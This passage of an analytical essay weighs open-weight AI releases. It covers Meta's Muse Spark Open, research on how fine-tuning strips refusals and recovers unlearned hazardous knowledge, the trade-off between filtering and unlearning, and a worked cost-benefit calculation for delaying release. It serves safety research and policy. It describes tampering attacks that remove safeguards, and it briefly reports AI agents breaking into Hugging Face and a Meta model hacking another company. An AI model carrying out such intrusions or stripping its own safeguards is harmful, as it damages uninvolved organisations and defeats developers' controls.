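Muse Spark Open is a harder case, because it is close to the model that Meta had declined to publish. It has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and can take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once. Arab48 reports that it accepts text, images, audio and video. It can run on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers linked together, which a small company could easily afford but most households could not.

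Meta has said little about how it changed the model. The Free Press Journal, summarising a PyTorch blog post, reports that the open version received extra safety training to make it harder to misuse when run without external guardrails. Nothing in that description suggests that Meta removed knowledge from the model or retrained it on different data. Meta seems to have strengthened the model's refusals and left its underlying abilities alone.

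On 10 August Meta promised the weights of version 1.2 "in the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), and it published them more than nine weeks later. The safety training could explain the wait, but so could Meta's wish to have Muse Wonder on sale first.

Meta had already rated Muse Spark 1.1 "high" before safeguards, so its own rules almost certainly required it to run a worst-case fine-tuning test on Muse Spark Open and show that the risk of the published weights was "moderate or lower". Meta may have done this, but it does not appear to have published the result, so outsiders cannot tell whether the extra safety training survives further training by an attacker or whether Meta relied on some other argument.

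Meta could have argued that an equally able open model already existed. By Meta's own figures, Kimi K3, which people had been able to download since the summer, scored 48.0 on the virology test, less than two points below the original Muse Spark. The argument has gaps, because Muse Spark 1.2 is probably stronger than the original, and Meta's rules leave it unclear how much a rival's model counts. But it would be a sounder reason for the release than added refusals.

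Wang expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes this, according to TechCentral.ie. Many of them will want to adapt the model, so further training is a normal use of the weights as well as a possible method of attack.

### What a refusal rate measures

Meta's published example of an adequate biological safeguard is a refusal rate, which is a suitable measure for a hosted model. Suppose a model could correctly answer a share *a* of a set of dangerous questions and refuses a share *r* of the set. If refusals fall evenly across the questions, a user gets a correct answer about *a*(1 − *r*) of the time. A hosted model that could answer half the questions but refuses 98 per cent gives a correct answer to one in a hundred. The developer keeps control of *r* for as long as it hosts the model.

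Anyone who downloads the weights can train *r* down to nearly zero, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The same user then gets a correct answer half the time, and the 98 per cent measured before release no longer affects the result. Training in biology could raise *a* as well. The decision to release weights has to be based on *a*, measured after the kind of training an attacker could afford.

The way developers train for refusals also makes the scores less informative. Meta writes that the safety stage of Glimmer's training "hillclimbs on content safety evaluations", meaning that its staff tested successive versions and adjusted the training until the scores improved. This is a sensible way to build a well-behaved product, but it makes the scores weaker evidence of how the model will respond to requests unlike those in the test.

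Refusals in open weights still provide some protection. Companies such as Together AI and Baseten serve Muse Spark Open to customers, who get the refusals along with any filters the company adds. A casual user who downloads the official file also gets the refusals. They don't stop someone who finds a modified copy with the refusals removed.

Some developers of open models test both refusals and ability. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer of Beam, an open model from November 2026, used BioTIER alongside questions about biological knowledge and tasks in which the model uses software tools. The developer compared Beam with twelve open models, including Muse Glimmer, and rated Beam's effect "Limited" in all four of its catastrophic-risk categories. Each BioTIER prompt was a single question without tools, so the knowledge and tool-use results matter most for a model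 that people can retrain.

### How long the changes last

Researchers measure how durable an alteration is by training the altered model on the hazardous subject and counting the steps before the ability returns. Changes made after pretraining do poorly on this test. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested leading unlearning methods against five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of attack that altered the model itself, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. Further training undid the unlearning within 16 steps.

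A recovery that fast suggests that the model never lost the knowledge. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Their recovery training restored 88 per cent of the models' pre-unlearning accuracy on facts that the training had not included. Unlearning had mostly taught the models not to show what they knew. A developer that only asked such a model questions would have concluded that the removal had worked.

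Other researchers have tried to design safeguards that resist retraining. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined some of these in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that even small changes to a test could make a seemingly durable safeguard fail, and that published results can easily make a method look stronger than it is. They advise developers to claim resistance only against a precisely described attacker. A claim that a model is "tamper-resistant" is therefore useful in a release decision only if it comes with the number of retraining steps, the data and the variety of attacks used in testing.

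Filtering hazardous text out of the pretraining data works much better than altering the model afterwards. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best earlier methods. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, and filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation used in training.

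The attack in that study did not take much compute, and a well-funded group could go further. The larger obstacle is getting enough text. At about three-quarters of a word per token, 300 million tokens is roughly 225 million words, or more than 2,000 long books, and the most useful material on the subject is hard to find. An attacker needs far more text to teach a model a new subject than to bring back what it has already learned.

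These results also have limits that matter for a model like Muse Spark Open. O'Brien and colleagues tested the durability of their own method, though they published the models so that others could attack them. Their models were less than a hundredth the size of Muse Spark Open, and a much larger model may use the ordinary biology left in its training data to work out some of what the filter removed. The researchers measured knowledge with harmless substitutes for dangerous questions, not with laboratory work.

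The most important limit of filtering is still that users can supply the missing documents themselves. According to The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem*, adding other safeguards to the filtering helped, but no defence in the study withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied it with documents. Filtering removes what a model remembers, so this weakness grows as models get better at looking things up. Muse Spark Open can take in about 750,000 words at once, enough for several textbooks, and Glimmer beat both its rivals on a test of searching the web for answers.

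Distillation can make unlearning last longer if the developer unlearns first and distils afterwards. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made a model unlearn a skill and then trained a fresh model to imitate the first. The new model copied the old one's behaviour but did not inherit its hidden ability, because the old model no longer displayed it. In small experiments with languages and arithmetic, the strongest version of the method matched a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation. It also made unlearning more durable on WMDP, but the team had not tried it on a model near the frontier.

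As far as Meta's account of the training shows, it did not suppress any subject in Muse Spark before using that model to train Muse Glimmer. Meta recorded Spark's scores while Spark was still in training, so Glimmer learned from scores that reflected all of Spark's knowledge, and whatever protection Glimmer offers comes from its size.

### Why biology is easier to leave out than hacking

Filtering works best when a dangerous ability depends on documents that a developer can recognise and do without. Much of the hazardous knowledge in virology sits in a limited number of specialist papers and protocols, and a model that has never read them can still write software, translate contracts and explain the immune system to a student. Thinking Machines Lab limits its hopes to dangerous abilities "that depend on specialized knowledge", and says that whether developers can reduce them is an active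 research question, not an established solution.

Filtering is not straightforward in biology, however. A light filter may achieve little, as OpenAI's results with gpt-oss suggest, while a vaccine laboratory needs much of what a strict one removes. The skill that ProtocolQA measures, noticing why an experiment failed, also comes partly from general scientific reasoning, which nobody would want to remove.

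Hacking depends much more on skills that developers train on purpose. To break into a system, a model has to read unfamiliar code, find a mistake in it, write a program that exploits the mistake, run it, read the error message and try again. A model that repairs software does nearly all of this. A developer could leave out collections of ready-made exploits, but a model can gain the same understanding from bug reports, security patches and ordinary programming courses. Developers of coding agents are also working to fix the poor use of time and tools that held gpt-oss back in OpenAI's hacking tests.

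GLM-5.3's unplanned jump in exploiting software flaws shows the same connection. Meta advertises Muse Spark Open for complex software engineering and long-running tasks, so removing its hacking skill would probably make it a much worse product. It would also hurt defenders, who need the same skill to find flaws before attackers do.

### Which repairs a late warning leaves open

A developer that learns of a biological hazard after training has no quick fix that lasts. More refusal training takes little time and improves the model for people who use it as published, but it does not lower the risk from people who retrain it. Unlearning is nearly as quick and, on the evidence so far, nearly as easy to undo. Either method may be worth using for a closed release, where users can only send prompts, but neither justifies moving a model from "high" to "moderate" for publication unless the developer's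 own worst-case fine-tuning fails to undo the change.

The repairs that last take much of the compute of a new training run. The developer can pretrain again on filtered data, or suppress the model's knowledge of the subject and distil the result into a fresh model, which may take somewhat less compute but has only been shown to work at small scale. It can also publish a smaller model, as Meta did, if that model tests well below the threshold. That also takes a long training run. Meta's design experiments for Glimmer assumed 550 tokens of training text per parameter, which would be about 16 trillion tokens for the full model. Meta also had to start recording Muse Spark's scores during its pretraining, well before it had a final safety rating.

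If a model's hacking ability jumped during post-training, as with GLM-5.3, the developer can still release the version from before the jump, or repeat the post-training with different rewards. The released model would lose some coding skill, and a team with similar resources could recreate the missing hacking ability, but the developer would not have to repeat pretraining, which is the expensive stage. These options are usually unavailable for biological hazards, because a model usually acquires hazardous biological capabilities during pretraining, and there may be no earlier version that is both useful and free of them.

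Before training begins, when filtering is cheap, a developer has to decide whether to filter the training data. If it intends to publish the weights, it has little reason not to filter out biology data, even if it expects the model to test well below the threshold, because getting the same protection later would cost far more. It could also train a small filtered model alongside the main one, so that it has something to publish if the main one has to stay closed.

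*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) describes a method that could let developers wait until after training to decide whether to remove hazardous knowledge. During pretraining, the researchers steered what a small model learned about biology into a designated part of the network, which they could then delete. Restoring the deleted knowledge took seven times as many steps of further training as it did after a standard unlearning method. In principle, a developer could train once, keep the complete model on its own servers and publish a version with that part deleted. However, the researchers tested the method on a model trained on Wikipedia, which is far less capable than Muse Spark, and a developer would still have to decide before training which subjects it might later want to remove.

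## What holding a model back costs, and when it is worth it

A developer loses something whenever it delays, closes or rebuilds a model it meant to publish. It has already paid for the training, its rivals keep releasing models, and the people who wanted the weights build on something else. gpt-oss and Muse Spark give some idea of how large these losses are. OpenAI held gpt-oss for about three weeks in the summer of 2025. Meta launched Muse Spark as a hosted product in April 2026 and published an open version in October. The October weights came from a later and probably stronger version, so Meta did not hold one model for six months.

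### The training bill

The final training run for gpt-oss-120b took roughly $4 million of computing at rental prices, and the full cost was higher because that figure leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments. OpenAI had already spent the money when it announced the July delay, and giving the weights away would not bring it back. Economists call this a sunk cost and advise ignoring it. The decision should depend on how much more the model will be worth under one option than under another.

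How much a developer loses by holding a model back depends on what else it can do with the model. Meta could put Muse Spark into its own products and use it to train Muse Glimmer, so it kept most of the model's value without publishing it. OpenAI would have kept much less of the value of gpt-oss. It already sold access to o4-mini, which was about as strong, so a hosted gpt-oss would have attracted few new customers. A developer whose open model is no better than its hosted ones loses nearly all of the model's value if it cancels the release.

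Filtering a model's training data more strictly is cheap only before training. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train small models. If that share held for a model the size of gpt-oss, stricter filtering before training would have added at most about $40,000 to its computing bill. Staff time to decide what to remove would have added to the cost, but making the same change in July 2025 would have meant paying for most of the run again.

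### What three weeks cost gpt-oss

Downloads are the best public measure of how widely people adopt an open model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models, mostly on Hugging Face. One week after its release, gpt-oss-120b had 429,000 downloads. It had 2.7 million after 30 days, 21.5 million after 180 days and 37.8 million by 23 May 2026.

Between February and May 2026, people downloaded the model about 147,000 times a day. If OpenAI had not delayed publication by three weeks, and downloads had otherwise followed the same curve, the model would have had roughly 3 million more by May, which is 7 or 8 per cent of the total.

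The true loss would be larger if rivals had used those weeks to win developers over for good, but there is no sign of that in the data. Lambert and Brand compare each model with the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. gpt-oss-120b had 19 times as many downloads as that benchmark after a week and 20 times as many after 180 days. By contrast, MiniMax M2.1, a Chinese model in the same size class, started at about four times the benchmark and fell below it within two months. OpenAI is unusually famous, though, and a less well-known developer might lose more from the same delay.

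Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, while OpenAI was still holding back gpt-oss. The delay can't explain this, because the Chinese lead at the end of that month was 23 million downloads, and gpt-oss-120b gained fewer than 800,000 in its first two weeks. The smaller gpt-oss-20b was later almost twice as popular, but the two together would still have fallen well short of that lead.

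OpenAI probably wouldn't have taken first place on performance without the delay either. Chinese models had led other open models since late 2024, and Kimi K2 came out before OpenAI's planned release date. At the end of 2025, gpt-oss-120b was slightly behind MiniMax M2, an earlier Chinese model from the same family as M2.1, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*.

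Some of what OpenAI lost went to its rivals. A programmer who wanted a strong open model on 20 July could use Kimi K2, and so lost only the difference between it and OpenAI's model for a few weeks. Counting the missing downloads therefore overstates the public's loss.

Download counts are a crude measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including requests from automated tests. A company that copies the files once and serves thousands of customers counts as a single download.

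### What the closed launch cost Meta

GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 all came out between Meta's closed launch in April and its release of Muse Spark Open in October. Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026) reports that Meta's benchmarks still suggest Muse Spark Open beats GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 on agentic tasks and visual reasoning. The April model had been weak at agentic work, but Meta kept improving it while the weights stayed private. If Meta's figures are right, it may therefore rank no lower among open models than it would have in the spring.

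Meta still lost half a year in which developers could have built on its best model. *The ATOM Report* stops in May 2026, so it cannot show how much that was worth, but it shows that Meta's position had weakened long before Muse Spark. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Llama's share of the traffic to open models fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August. (OpenRouter supplied figures only for the ten most used open models each month, so zero means no Llama model was among them.) The share of newly published fine-tuned models that were based on Meta's models fell from 44 per cent in August 2024 to 11 per cent in February 2026.

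Llama was still the most downloaded Western model family at the end of 2025, even though Meta had stopped updating it. Traffic can move to a better model within months, but software that already uses an old model may keep using it for years. A developer that releases late therefore loses users mostly among people choosing a model for a new project.

Those choices tend to converge on a few models. In its spring review of open source, Hugging Face (2026) reported that the 200 most downloaded models accounted for 49.6 per cent of all downloads, and that about half of the models on the site had fewer than 200 downloads each. A developer that releases a model after people have settled on a standard could lose far more than a few weeks of use. A company without an established following has reason to fear this, but gpt-oss kept its lead over models of its size despite the delay.

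Meta also limited the benefits of its own release. According to Financial Express, a business with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate licence to sell access to Muse Spark Open through an API, whereas DeepSeek lets anyone host its models. Engadget estimates that running Muse Spark Open on four Mac Studio computers would cost roughly $38,000. Meta was willing to give up some of the adoption it would lose through a delay in order to protect its revenue.

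### Research and defence

Most of the evidence on whether unlearning and data filtering withstand an attacker comes from researchers who retrained models. But O'Brien and colleagues learned a good deal from small models, so researchers lose little if a developer holds back one large model for a few weeks. A lasting refusal to publish capable models would hurt research more, because nobody outside the companies could check whether the same methods work on them.

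Hugging Face's response to the July 2026 break-in is the clearest example of an open model helping defenders. Hosted models refused much of the investigative work, and Fortune (2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attackers' log of more than 17,000 events was full of real attack commands, and the filters couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The company then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which kept the stolen credentials in the log inside its network, and finished in hours work that would normally take days.

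The company added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it shared its experience with the providers. Vetted access to a hosted model would solve part of the problem, but it would not help a team that is unwilling to send the evidence to another company.

How much a delay would have hurt depends on its length. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 about four weeks before the attack, so a two-week wait would have made no difference to Hugging Face. If Z.ai had waited two months, Hugging Face would have had to use an older open model, such as GLM-5, which might or might not have been good enough.

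A developer estimating marginal risk may discount the harm of a release because attackers can already use similar public models, such as GLM-5.2. It should then discount the benefit too, because hospitals and security teams can use the same models.

### The argument of summer 2026

In July 2026, US officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models. On 24 July, a group of companies published a letter opposing such limits, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter had 77 signatories when Dario Amodei responded three days later, according to PPC Land (2026), and more than 270 by 3 August. Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), but Anthropic did not.

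The signatories argue that open weights let a start-up or university use advanced AI without training its own model, keep customers from depending on one supplier, and hold prices down through competition. They concede that once weights are released, the developer can't control them and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". But they argue that defenders need models of similar strength because attackers already use advanced AI. They add that closed systems can fail in ways outsiders never see, and that if there were only a few closed providers, each would be a single point of failure.

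These are good arguments against a ban, which the signatories were opposing, but they are much less useful to a developer whose own model tests close to a threshold. Meta signed three months after keeping Muse Spark closed because of the model's biology results. The signatories also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That rule is sensible for a product that its maker can recall, but with published weights the evidence would arrive too late for the developer to act on it.

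Zuckerberg went further in his essay of 10 August. He regards control of superintelligence by a few people, companies or governments as the main danger (ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026) and calls "balance of power" the foundation of safety (quoted in the Washington Examiner, *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*). The idea suits cybersecurity fairly well, because a company that has the attacker's model can find its own flaws first. It is weaker in biology, where one group with a pathogen can do great harm however many laboratories have the same model.

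Amodei made a similar point about biology in his reply, which Anthropic published. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. But he denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and noted that banning American businesses from using them would not stop criminals. He proposed mandatory safety testing for both open and closed models, with an exemption for less capable ones.

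Both sides of this exchange have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which free models undercut on price, and many signatories sell chips or cloud computing to people who run open models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's concerns about cyberattacks credible, but warns that restrictions may favour large AI companies and will not keep sophisticated attackers from powerful tools.

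Amodei and the signatories both reject a ban, so they disagree less than the headlines suggested. Before seeing evidence about a particular model, the signatories expect openness to help defenders on balance, while Amodei wants tests to settle the question for each model before release. Testing is the better rule for a near-threshold model, but the gpt-oss tests show that the results may be ambiguous, in which case the developer still has to decide whether to publish or wait.

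### Why waiting can have a value of its own

Economists have already worked out a general answer. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop wild land now or wait. An owner who waits can still develop the land later, but an owner who develops it cannot restore it. In the meantime, the owner may learn more about what the land is worth developed or wild.

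Arrow and Fisher showed that an owner who compares only today's average estimates of the benefits will develop too readily, because developing now removes the chance to act on what the owner would have learned by waiting. An irreversible choice therefore has to beat the alternative by an extra margin, now usually called the quasi-option value. This margin applies even to an owner who cares only about the average result.

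Publishing weights, like developing the land, is hard to undo, so the same argument applies as long as the tests could change the developer's decision. The argument is weaker if waiting also does permanent damage, as in Zuckerberg's worry about concentrated power. If a few companies gained lasting control of AI because nobody published strong models, that could be hard to undo too. Delaying one model by a few weeks is very unlikely to have that effect, though a general rule against publishing might.

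### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented, and none is an estimate for a real model. Suppose that publishing a model brings a benefit of 100 in any unit. If the model is over the hazard threshold, publishing it also causes an average marginal harm of 3,000. Let *p* be the probability that it is over. Publishing now is worth

100 − 3,000*p*.

The developer could instead delay and test first, which costs 15 per cent of the benefit. The tests catch 80 per cent of dangerous models and never flag a safe one. A model that the tests catch stays closed and earns 30 as a hosted product. There are three possible results:

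- The model is safe (probability 1 − *p*), and the developer publishes it for a benefit of 85.
- The model is dangerous and the tests catch it (probability 0.8*p*), so it earns 30.
- The model is dangerous and the tests miss it (probability 0.2*p*), so publishing brings 85 − 3,000 = −2,915.

Weighting each result by its probability gives 85(1 − *p*) + 24*p* − 583*p*, or

85 − 644*p*.

Testing first is better when 85 − 644*p* is greater than 100 − 3,000*p*, which is true when *p* is above 15/2,356, or about 0.64 per cent. At *p* = 2 per cent, publishing now is worth 40 and testing first is worth about 72, because the certain loss of 15 is small compared with a 2 per cent chance of losing 3,000.

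Suppose that similar models are already public, so the marginal harm is only 300. Publishing now is worth 100 − 300*p* and testing first 85 − 104*p*, so the break-even probability rises to about 7.7 per cent. A developer that put the chance that its model was over the threshold at 5 per cent should test first in the original case but publish immediately in this one.

The second result assumes that the benefit stays at 100. If the similar public models also reduce the benefit of release, the loss from delay and the model's value as a closed product to a tenth, every term shrinks by the same factor and the break-even returns to 0.64 per cent. A low marginal harm justifies a quick release only if the new model offers users much that the public ones don't.

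A developer can also skip the tests and keep the model closed, which has a value of 30. With a harm of 3,000, this is better than testing first once *p* exceeds about 8.5 per cent, because a model that passes the tests is still too likely to be hazardous. With a harm of 300, *p* must exceed about 53 per cent.

### How the answer changes

The break-even moves if the tests are worse or the wait is longer. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

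| Assumption | Break-even *p*, harm 3,000 | Break-even *p*, harm 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.64% | 7.7% |
| Tests wrongly flag 10% of safe models, which then stay closed | 0.87% | 10.2% |
| Delay costs 30 instead of 15 | 1.27% | 14.4% |
| Tests catch 40% of dangerous models instead of 80% | 1.27% | 15.3% |

False alarms do less damage here than a long wait, because a wrongly flagged model is still worth 30 as a hosted product. They would do more damage for a model like gpt-oss, whose hosted version would have been worth little. But by the download estimate for gpt-oss, a three-week wait loses about 7.5 per cent of the benefit, half of what the example assumes. With that figure and a harm of 3,000, the break-even falls to about 0.3 per cent.

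The developer can also shorten the wait without testing less, by running some of the worst-case fine-tuning on a partly trained version and giving officials the early access that Zuckerberg proposed.

### The inputs nobody can measure well

The probability *p* is the hardest number to defend. OpenAI reported that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was below High, without saying how sure it was. Its staff may have put the chance that they were wrong at 1 per cent or at 10 per cent. With a harm of 3,000, either figure would justify testing, but with a harm of 300, only the higher one would. A developer therefore doesn't always need a precise *p*, but it does need to know whether *p* is above or below the break-even.

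The size of the harm is just as uncertain and matters about as much, since doubling the harm roughly halves the break-even. In the example, the harm of 3,000 is thirty times the benefit. If publishing a model were worth $1 billion to its users, the harm would be $30 billion, equivalent to a one-in-ten chance of a $300 billion disaster. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, so the number isn't obviously too large. But nobody has a record of past attacks from which to calculate the chance that someone would use a given model to cause such a disaster.

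The 80 per cent catch rate is also a guess. To measure it, a developer would need to run its tests on a set of models known to be dangerous and count how many were flagged. It could at least check whether the tests flag the hosted models it already rates "high". Even perfect tests would lower the break-even only from 0.64 to 0.51 per cent.

The benefit is easier to estimate but still uncertain, because a download may come from a hospital that depends on the model or from an automated script that fetches the same file every night. A developer should therefore run the calculation with a range of values. If testing first is the better choice throughout the plausible range, the uncertainty is no reason to release sooner.

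### Who pays for waiting and who pays for the harm

Delaying a release loses the developer users, revenue and prestige, but most of the harm from a dangerous release falls on strangers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face had to rebuild its machines, replace its credentials and work with outside forensic specialists. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports that a Meta model hacked another company a few weeks later. Both victims could find out whose model had attacked them, but the victim of an attack with a modified open model might never learn which developer had published the original.

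In the worked example, suppose the developer expects to bear only a tenth of the harm, through lawsuits and a damaged reputation. It would count the harm as 300 instead of 3,000, and its break-even probability would be 7.7 per cent, compared with 0.64 per cent for the public. At any probability between the two, the developer would do better to publish at once, even though the public would be better off if it tested first.

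Incentives can also make developers too cautious. A company that gives its weights away gets only part of the benefit, and one that sells a hosted model may keep the weights closed to protect sales even when releasing them would be safe and useful. Meta is probably doing this with its best models.

A developer loses more by stopping a release it has publicly promised. Early in 2025 Altman admitted that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" about sharing its models, according to Fortune (2025), and two months later he promised an open one. By July, cancelling would have looked like another change of heart as well as a safety decision. In the example, if breaking a promised date adds 10 to the loss from waiting, testing first must make up 25 instead of 15, and the break-even rises from 0.64 to about 1.06 per cent. The developer therefore needs a stronger suspicion before it will wait, even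 though the model is no safer.

Meta put itself under this kind of pressure in August by promising to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. It did not publish them until October, after extra safety training. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China's AI dominance* (2026) reports that Meta said the model passed release criteria based on Meta's own framework. Meta therefore promised the release, wrote the criteria and judged whether the model met them.

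A developer can limit what it loses by holding a model back if it words its early announcements carefully. It can promise an open model without naming a version, which lets it substitute a smaller or filtered one, and it can set the release date only after the worst-case tests. Altman did part of this in March 2025 by promising tests before the release, but he did not say what result would stop the release.
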